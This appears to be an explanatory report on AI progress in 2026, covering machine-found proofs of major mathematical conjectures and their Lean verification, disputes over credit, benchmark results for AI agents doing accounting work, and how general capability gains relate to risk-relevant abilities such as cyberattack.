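# AI progress in mathematics and back-office work, and what it implies for dangerous capabilities and policy

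## What is a general capability gain, and what makes a gain relevant to risk?

A capability is something that an AI model can do, such as proving a theorem, writing a program or reconciling a bank statement. A capability gain is an improvement in that ability from one model to the next. The gains of 2026 were large and very uneven. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two weeks later, Andon Labs released *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which AI models started and ran fifteen real businesses, all of which lost money.

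The newsletter Understanding AI offers two interpretations of the proof. It may be a sign that AI is close to a dangerous level of general ability. Or the kind of intelligence it required may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, in which case a model could solve the hardest problem in number theory and still struggle to plan a wedding. Governments and AI companies must decide which kinds of progress should trigger new rules, so they have to act on one interpretation or the other.

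### Models, agents and how to measure them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic (2026) announced in April without releasing it. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, files, code or email. The models in Andon Labs' test worked as agents, and each business they ran came with a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

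Back-office work keeps an organisation running internally, and includes bookkeeping, payroll, purchasing and reporting. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an agent named Luna decides on the staff's requests for time off. Running a business also involves choosing what to sell and finding people to buy it. A business with perfect accounts can still lose money, so the fifteen losses are only indirect evidence about office work.

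A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, which lets researchers compare models. HumanEval, for instance, scores models on short programming problems. Most benchmarks report the share of tasks a model gets right, which is a poor measure of how demanding the tasks are. The time horizon is meant to account for that difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. At the 50% horizon, the agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires the agent to succeed more often.

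This measure expresses the length of a task as the time a human would need to complete it. A model with a twelve-hour horizon may finish a twelve-hour task much sooner. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a twelve-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so there were too few failures to establish an upper limit.

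### General gains, specific gains and risk

A general gain improves performance on many kinds of task at once, while a specific gain improves one identifiable ability, such as breaking into computer networks. One model can have both. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes Mythos Preview as broadly better than Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older, and that is a general gain. Mythos Preview was also strikingly good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It is not obvious from a single model's scores whether that skill was a specific gain or only the effect of the general gain on a security test.

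Psychologists met the same problem in human intelligence testing, and researchers have carried their method over to AI. In its simplest form it treats the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* as a sum:

score(*m*, *b*) = *a*(*b*) + *w*(*b*) × *g*(*m*) + *s*(*m*, *b*)

Here *g*(*m*) is a general ability that the model brings to every benchmark, and *w*(*b*) is the weight of that ability on benchmark *b*. The term *a*(*b*) accounts for differences in difficulty between benchmarks, and *s*(*m*, *b*) is the remainder, the model's particular strength or weakness on that benchmark. A general gain raises *g*, while a specific gain raises *s* on one benchmark or a few closely related ones. How much a general gain adds to a dangerous ability depends on *w* for the tests of that ability, which might be large for hacking and small for another ability.

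A model can improve across many domains and remain much weaker in some than in others. METR (2026) found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use, which requires reading a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about 7 to 18 minutes in visual computer use. If both horizons doubled in the same few months, the gain would be general, but the model would still be poor at on-screen clerical work.

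A risk-relevant capability is an ability that could directly enable or speed up serious harm. The usual candidates are cyberattack, weapons development and automated AI research, in which models build better models. Many specific gains are not relevant to risk. For example, METR estimates that one Claude model from 2025 has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. If a successor extended this to an hour, that would be a remarkable specific gain, but it would not threaten anyone.

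The definition includes the word "directly" because almost any skill helps a little with almost any project, including harmful ones. An ability becomes relevant to risk when it supplies something that people who want to do harm would otherwise lack, and when nothing else is likely to stop them. Expert skill is much of what a hacker needs. Someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory practice, so the same improvement in a model's knowledge may increase the danger from biological weapons less, or later.

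### The inference in four steps

After the Riemann proof, several prominent people argued from success in mathematics to danger elsewhere. The most explicit was Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Written out in full, and with office work added as a second field of progress, the inference runs as follows:

1. AI models have improved at mathematics and at office work.
2. Gains in fields so far apart reflect something general in the models.
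3. Whatever is general also raises dangerous abilities.
4. Policy should therefore respond to the general gain.

Wang's version ranks tasks by difficulty. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'* reports his view that the hardest problems of a school mathematics competition already demanded more raw intelligence than everyday engineering or security work, and that models passed that mark in December 2024. Over the next two years, developers added missing pieces such as field-specific knowledge and the ability to act as agents, and strong coding and cyber skills followed. He considers the Riemann hypothesis harder than the hardest problems of nearly every other field, so he expects the pattern to repeat with AI research and weapons research. He sees know-how, "plumbing" and experiments as the remaining obstacles.

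The fifteen failed businesses fit this account surprisingly well, since nobody thinks that selling funeral programmes takes more intelligence than number theory. But they also complicate it, because if missing know-how and infrastructure can keep a model from turning a profit, they may also keep it from producing a working weapon. We cannot estimate how long such obstacles will last from a ranking of intellectual difficulty.

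Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, makes a narrower claim in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including, he says, improving AI itself. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is well short of weapons grade but made on a process line that may go further. On this view, the gain is general only across tasks that can be tested. A model could then fail as a shopkeeper, whose decisions are slow and costly to test, and still succeed as a hacker, whose attacks either work or fail.

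### What evidence bears on each step

Measuring whether models have improved requires different methods for mathematics and office work. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct, and one success is enough because a proved theorem stays proved. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the volunteers and organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified Alpöge's proof within a day. Office work has to be done reliably; payroll, for example, has to be right every month. The evidence for it therefore consists of repeated trials on realistic tasks, experiments in working businesses and companies' own records of what their agents finish. Lee notes that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that their goals may shift midway, and that colleagues can disagree about whether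 somebody did the job well.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks with clear-cut answers, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google put the time horizon for real work far below what forecasts built on METR's chart predict. He still calls the real-world abilities impressive, and disputes only the size and speed of the gains.

The main evidence that something general lies behind the gains is that scores on different benchmarks tend to move together. Researchers compute the correlation between each pair of benchmarks across many models, then estimate how much of the variation in scores a single factor can explain. *One Capability or Many* (2026) puts that share at 79.4%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also finds a single dominant factor, but it reports almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval and a benchmark of hard general knowledge.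 Some of that paper's correlations may rest on as few as five models, so neither its dominant factor nor the weak HumanEval correlation is very secure.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model one capability number and finds that this number predicts benchmark scores well. The paper acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe a model, and cites an analysis that found a second axis of strength at coding combined with weakness at vision and mathematics, a profile then common in Claude models. Within a year, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so a model family's specific weakness can evidently disappear quickly.

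A dominant axis is weaker evidence for a common cause than the percentages suggest. Each new model tends to get more computation, more data and more training on particular skills, so scores would rise together even if each gain came from a separate effort. The axis also covers only the abilities included in the table. Tests of less tidy work help fill that gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests of abilities that bear on AI research, including tasks that call for judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If gains are smaller wherever a computer cannot check the result, they are general only within work that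 a computer can check.

The claim that general gains raise dangerous abilities needs evidence that links the two in the same models. One kind is statistical, such as how well a model's general score predicts its score on hacking tests. Another is a dangerous ability that appears without anyone training for it. Rathod (2026), a blogger, quotes Anthropic describing Mythos Preview's hacking skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is good evidence of spillover because it comes from the people who trained the model, but the spillover is between closely related skills, since writing software and breaking it draw on much the same knowledge. It does not establish that getting better at proofs or bookkeeping would have had the same effect. A much more direct test would be to train a model further on mathematics alone and measure its hacking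 ability before and after.

Whether policy should respond to general gains or to specific dangerous abilities is partly a question of values, so measuring models cannot settle it alone. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for an industry-wide cap on AI development, which would respond to general gains. Anthropic responded to a specific gain, in hacking, when it limited Mythos Preview to a handpicked group of companies, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports. The relevant evidence concerns the rules as much as the models: how early a trigger goes off, how often it catches a harmless model, how often it misses a harmful one, and what is lost through delay. Someone could accept that general gains increase dangerous abilities and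 still prefer to test for hacking directly, or doubt the link and still want a general trigger because they think tests for weapons-related abilities are too poor to rely on.

### Why cyber ability is the usual example

Most arguments about specific dangers turn to cyberattack, because of the available evidence as well as the potential harm. The skill is close to coding, where models have advanced quickly, and Anthropic says that models can now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It is also comparatively easy to test, because researchers can have a model attack an isolated network and see whether it gets in. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked cyber ability since 2023, first with questions in a chat window, then with capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden marker, and later with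 simulated attacks of many steps. A cyber gain has already changed how a company released a model. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names Mythos Preview's ability to develop attacks as a primary motive for its restricted rollout. The harm could also come quickly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, identifies the central risk as defenders failing to keep pace with attackers, who have stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automating their work. Because cyber ability is close to coding and a computer can check the results, it is both convenient to study and a favourable case for inferring danger from general gains. Biological weapons work is much further from coding, and its results are much harder for a computer to check.

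## How good are AI models at proving new mathematics?

In 2026 AI models went from solving contest problems to settling questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. An unreleased OpenAI model had already solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025). But contest problems have known answers that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours, whereas nobody knows in advance whether existing methods can solve an open research problem.

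In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten research questions whose authors had kept their answers private. OpenAI (2026) considers at least five of the model's ten attempts very likely correct. It had also thought the attempt at the second question was correct, until outside analysis persuaded it otherwise. Developers can miss an error in a long proof by their own model, which is why computer checking mattered so much later in the year.

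### The results of 2026

On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, a square grid gives about 2*n*, and a carefully scaled grid gives slightly more, *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*) for some constant C. The extra exponent, C/log log *n*, shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the extra exponent would do so for every arrangement. According to OpenAI (2026), the model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. At a million points, *n*^0.014 is only about 1.2, but any fixed δ above zero disproves the conjecture because the extra exponent no longer shrinks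 to zero as *n* grows.

Two results in July came from models that the public could use. Alberto (2026), who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture on 10 July. According to this 50-year-old conjecture, if a network stays in one piece when any single link is cut, one can choose a set of loops that together cover every link exactly twice. Ten days later, Alpöge announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture was that if a transformation built from polynomials can be undone near every point, a single polynomial formula undoes it everywhere.

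OpenAI followed on 1 August with ten results from an internal version of Astra, which was then its next major model. One is a tighter limit on how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Another proves that some groups, which are mathematical systems of symmetries, cannot be closely approximated by finite groups. A third shows that a network whose links each have one of *k* colours can be far larger than previously proved without containing a triangle of a single colour. One of the ten is relevant to the lattice problems behind some newer encryption.

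The Navier–Stokes result came on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treated as a continuous substance. Engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast weather, but nobody knew whether the equations could break down, with a fluid that starts out smooth reaching infinite speed in a finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced a stronger solution, according to Understanding AI.

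On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the unique games conjecture and a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The unique games conjecture says that, for a certain kind of puzzle, it is extremely hard even to tell an almost solvable case from a hopeless one. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are spread. It says that every zero apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on has a real part of exactly 1/2. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) explains that the October result ruled out zeros with a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry confined the other zeros to a strip between 1/8 and 7/8. Previously, mathematicians could exclude only a region that narrowed as the imaginary part grew.

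The October release also settled the four-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Within three weeks, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). This result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension.

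Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). That problem compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas differ only in plus and minus signs. A computer can find the determinant quickly, but the new proofs show that no method using only addition and multiplication can find the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size, *n*. In August Astra had shown only that a formula for the permanent must grow at least about as fast as *n*^4/log *n*, which did not rule out an efficient one.

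### How a model finds a proof, and what people do

The Navier–Stokes run shows how much organisation can go into a proof. On 1 September OpenAI's staff heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set agents to work on all the open ones. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups had to prove that a fluid's flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group.

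The staff also tried easier problems, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on these for about 50 hours and found a breakdown. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and switched them to a version of the model with more training when one became available. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of roughly 10,000 agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the start. Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

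According to OpenAI, people supplied no step of the argument. They chose the target, decided when to concentrate on it, and carried ideas between groups, much as the head of a large laboratory does. Nobody has published a comparison showing how the agents would have done without this help.

Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports OpenAI's estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten Astra solutions at about $2,000 in tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the $2,000 covers only successful attempts. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, in a comment included in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra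 Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

People did less of the searching in the other OpenAI cases. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI tested a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and it produced the proof. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. For the ten Astra results, the model found the arguments, worked with people to turn them into manuscripts, and translated them into Lean. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports Alpöge's statement that the public Claude Fable reproduced about half of the ten results within a day, working alone from a generic prompt and without the internet.

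The October release involved the least steering. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The prompt included an instruction to present a full solution even if the problem was "open" (Mowshowitz, 2026). The work on the zeta function departed from the standard procedure. A person edited one of its write-ups, and it drew on techniques that the mathematicians Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed earlier. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the single-prompt account as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. His doubt concerns how the proofs came about, and a proof that passes Lean's check is correct however much help the model had.

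### How Lean checks a proof

A proof in Lean consists of a statement of the theorem, written as code, and an argument in which every step must follow from the axioms, a definition or a theorem that Lean has already accepted. A small program called the kernel checks the steps and rejects the proof if there is a gap. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages so that they can check the same proof with more than one. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others too, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The kernel follows fixed rules and is separate from the model that wrote the proof, so making a faulty argument more persuasive doesn't help it pass.

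The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. If someone wrote the Riemann hypothesis in Lean with a mistake in the definition of the zeta function, the kernel might accept a valid proof of something easy and irrelevant. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. The axioms used in the proof also need checking, because an author could add the desired conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

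This reading takes much less work than checking the whole argument. For the Astra results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that OpenAI supplied a list of twelve main statements, with the axioms that each one uses. To check whether the translation is faithful, a reader can read those twelve statements instead of a 249-page paper. For the Riemann hypothesis, human experts had written a formal statement before any AI proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe this statement, which they added to Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean. Mathematicians could then compare any later claim with it.

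### The Riemann proof, from first idea to 76,000 lines

The Riemann hypothesis is also a claim about counting. Let ψ(*X*) be a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to *X*. On average it is close to *X*, and the hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the error:

|ψ(*X*) − *X*| ≤ C × √*X* × (log *X*)²

for some constant C and all *X* from 2 upwards. Mathematicians had long since proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, builds a function that equals zero many times over at each of the points to be counted. The number of times is the "multiplicity" of the zero. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros, so there cannot be too many points. One detects multiplicity by differentiating the function, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so Stepanov's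 argument did not carry over.

In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in part, Alpöge explains who contributed what to the proof. Alpöge chose the approach. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. The ideas from the simplified setting led him and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts in place of multiplicity. Theta lifts are operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts for a count up to *X*. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments, and that Claude far outpaced him towards the end.

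Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method. By 16 November, 41 days later, he and Claude had proved a more general form of the hypothesis. The account is his own, and he works for the company that makes Claude, a competitor of OpenAI, but he still credits himself with a substantial part of the work. In this collaboration, an expert number theorist picked the direction, and it is unclear whether Claude would have found it alone or whether a less skilled user could have led Claude there.

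Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper, which Understanding AI thinks is probably more than all the Lean code that humans have ever written. Within a day, independent mathematicians had run it through several proof checkers, which accepted every step. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that his own computer checks confirmed both versions. At 50 lines to a page, the proof had shrunk from about 340,000 pages to about 1,500. Specialists can at least begin to study the shorter version, while the first was useful only for establishing that the theorem is true.

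Mathematicians were also reading a rival draft of about 900 pages, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. He says it is far from ready.

### How often do the models succeed?

Famous successes reveal little about a model's reliability, since companies can keep quiet about failures. The October release is more informative because OpenAI said how many problems it had tried. But reports of the release give several totals, which count different things.

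| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| about 4,000 | problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 722 | manuscripts in the release of 6 October |
| 719 | manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three |
| 372 | families of related results |
| 706 | "significant results" in Understanding AI's account, which does not define them |

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result along with its consequences and alternative proofs. Dividing manuscripts by problems would therefore count some successes two or three times. The figure of 706 is probably also a count of papers, since it is so close to 722. Families are the better measure, giving a success rate of 372 / 4,000, or about 9%.

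This estimate is rough. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems that were too minor to include. Some families improve on what was known without fully solving a problem, and some of the proofs may be wrong. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. It also reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point. If each family has one main result, about 156 successes were computer-checked, or 4% of the problems tried. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs.

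A success rate between 4% and 9% is extraordinary for open research problems, though it would be terrible for a payroll clerk. By one ranking that Mowshowitz cites, the release covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Failed attempts also take little computation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most intensive mode for subscribers. If every failed attempt took equally long, the company used about 32 hours of such computation for each family of results. No human mathematician could try 4,000 problems to find the few hundred they could solve.

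The estimate would be more reliable if outsiders chose the problems before anyone ran the model. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, has built a benchmark of this kind from 68 Erdős problems that were unsolved as of August 2026. The group warns that these problems are not a representative sample of mathematics, and OpenAI's 4,000 problems surely aren't either.

### Objections about credit and understanding

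Mathematicians have mostly accepted that the proofs are correct, but many object to how companies obtain and present them. After the Astra release, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the result on packing balls depended on an argument from a 2016 paper of his, which the manuscript presented as its own. He calls the practice systematic in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, found that the key step in another of the ten results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thinks OpenAI's mathematicians tried to give proper credit in the paper, and blames the company's publicity, which had said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI corrected that wording. It said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and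 would make small updates to the paper.

The quarrel over Navier–Stokes was more bitter. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, using AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had proved that solutions to the Euler equations with an outside force can break down. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem only after hearing of their work. He also said the company had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge works for a competitor. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on drafts of the pair's work, which had passed through Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes him as saying he got no answer.

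Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher whom Buckmaster named, called the allegations false and inflammatory. OpenAI confirms that a rumour prompted its effort and recognises that the pair were first to prove their Euler result. It denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before publication. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data derived from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. OpenAI's own Euler result was for a fluid with no outside force, so its agents did not copy the pair's theorem. It is harder to say whether the agents could have proved it without anything the two men had typed into Codex.

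On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by announcing an independent advisory group to help it review and release results. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the group would have no say in how fast the company pursues new results. In October OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians and followed some of its recommendations, but it did not publish the full prompts or the computing time for each problem, which the group had also asked for.

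A more serious complaint is that AI proofs offer little understanding, which better manners would not fix. James Maynard of Oxford, one of the 25, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was not written for humans and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, worries that companies are producing answers without insight into why a method works, which often matters more to mathematicians than the answer. He adds that companies rarely disclose failed approaches, which often lead to later discoveries, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*.

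The unit distance result suggests that mathematicians can gain understanding from a proof once they work on it. Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote the companion paper, gave a moderate yes to the question of whether the proof had taught them anything new about the problem. He said deep number theory had turned out to have far more to do with such geometric questions than they had suspected. By August other mathematicians had written at least five papers that built on the proof, including one that disproves another well-known conjecture. Tao wrote thousands of words, with the help of GPT-5.6, to make sense of Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Such work takes expert time, however, and there are few experts for the hundreds of manuscripts that a model can produce in one batch. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the major results.

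Opinions differ on how original the proofs are. Scientific American attributes the non-sofic groups result, and several other recent AI breakthroughs, to superhuman patience in fitting together ideas from the literature. But Tao considers it highly unlikely that Fable found its Jacobian counterexample by brute force, and the number theorist Arul Shankar credits the unit distance model with original and ingenious ideas. Much good human mathematics also combines known ideas in new ways, so the two descriptions differ less than they seem to. A clearer limit is that people had already posed all of these problems. In August, Brown said that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures, and most results since then have answered questions that mathematicians had already written down.

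## How much back-office work can AI agents complete reliably?

AI agents get many details of an office task right, but in the hardest tests they seldom finish a whole task without an error, which is a serious limitation for work that has to be right every month.

### Closing the books at ten simulated companies

At the end of each month, accountants "close the books" by checking that every transaction is in the right account and that separate records agree, and then producing reports. APEX-Accounting tests whether agents can do this work. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tasks for AI models, built it with Ramp, which sells finance software. The current version, described in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, has 10 simulated companies, 100 tasks and 1,475 grading criteria. The best model meets 71.5% of the criteria on average.

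Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (*APEX-Accounting*, 2026) recruited 42 accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience to build the original version, which had 160 tasks. Each company has its own accounting system, spreadsheets and PDFs, and the designers planted contradictions in them. The agent receives a short request, much as a junior accountant would, without a list of files or an explanation of the method. For a typical task, it has to find and read between seven and eight files.

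Some tasks involve reconciliation, or comparing two records that should agree and explaining any difference. Others involve entering transactions or explaining why spending differed from the budget. The hardest group includes accruals, which record a cost in the month it was incurred, even if the bill arrives later.

The experts wrote a list of equally weighted pass-or-fail criteria for each task. Another AI model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, grades the agent's final answer against the list without access to the steps that produced it. On a sample of 1,687 criteria, its grades matched the majority verdict of three human experts 97.1% of the time.

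### The law firm's missing $23,500

In one published task, a fictional Philadelphia law firm is closing its books for December 2024. Law firms often pay costs on a client's behalf and recover the money later. These advances are assets until the client repays them, because the client owes the firm money. Costs that the firm will not recover are expenses. The agent must compare the firm's list of advances with the balance in its accounting system, and check whether staff put each cost in the right category.

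The planted error involved $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers on a case called Whitfield. The firm had recorded the fees as an expense instead of an asset, which made its profit look too low by the same amount. To catch the error, the agent had to find the lawyers' bills and open an addendum that authorised the firm to recover the cost.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 worked through the task in 19 turns with 41 tool calls. It concluded that the list and the account agreed because both had a balance of zero. It also caught three mislabeled transactions worth $2,950. It retrieved the lawyers' bills but never opened the addendum, and it reported that the accounts needed no dollar adjustment. The matching balances were poor evidence for this, since a cost missing from both records would leave them equal.

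The answer met 11 of the 24 criteria, or 45.8%. An agent can meet some of the criteria just by reporting that a balance is $0.00. A manager who relied on this answer would have approved accounts that still contained the error the task was about.

### From partial credit to finished tasks

Benchek and colleagues also measured how often models met every criterion of a task. They ran nine models eight times on each of the 160 tasks. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is completely correct. Pass@8 is the share of tasks that a model gets completely right at least once in eight attempts, and pass^8 is the share that it gets right all eight times. These were the results for the four leading models in July 2026:

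| Model | Criteria met | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

The best pass^8 score, 2.6%, is about four tasks. On 58% of the tasks, no model got a completely correct answer in any run. The top criteria score has since risen from 56.4% to 71.5%, but Mercor also changed the set of tasks, so better models may not explain the whole rise. Mercor still finds that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

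People do much better than AI agents. To check the quality of the test, Benchek and colleagues gave 20 tasks to accountants who had not seen them before. The accountants agreed with the reference answer on every criterion in 19 of the 20.

The comparison is slightly biased against the models, because the designers started with 599 candidate tasks, on which frontier models scored consistently high, and kept only the ten companies where scores were lowest. An agent would probably do better on an ordinary month's bookkeeping than these figures suggest. But the designers also removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for more information, a skill that accountants need constantly.

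Grading errors also lower the completion rates. In the sample that experts checked, the AI judge wrongly rejected 21 of the 820 criteria that answers had met (2.6%). If these errors were random, a perfect answer to a task with 14 criteria would pass only about 70% of the time. Correcting for this would raise Fable 5's pass@1 from 9.5% to roughly 14%. The effect on pass^8 is probably larger, because one grading error in any of the eight runs fails the task.

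The models' own mistakes were mostly failures of reasoning. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) attributes to reasoning about seven in ten of the failures it classified in a sample of low-scoring runs from the top three models. In one run, Fable 5 treated a report by a charity's programme director as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. None of the failures came from misusing a tool. A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to its tools. One designed for accounting raised the criteria score by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

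A larger budget helped some models much more than others. Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a budget of $1 per task and 55.2% with a budget of $50, of which it spent about $32. Muse Spark came within four points of that score for about $5.

### Why meeting 70% of the criteria is not doing 70% of the job

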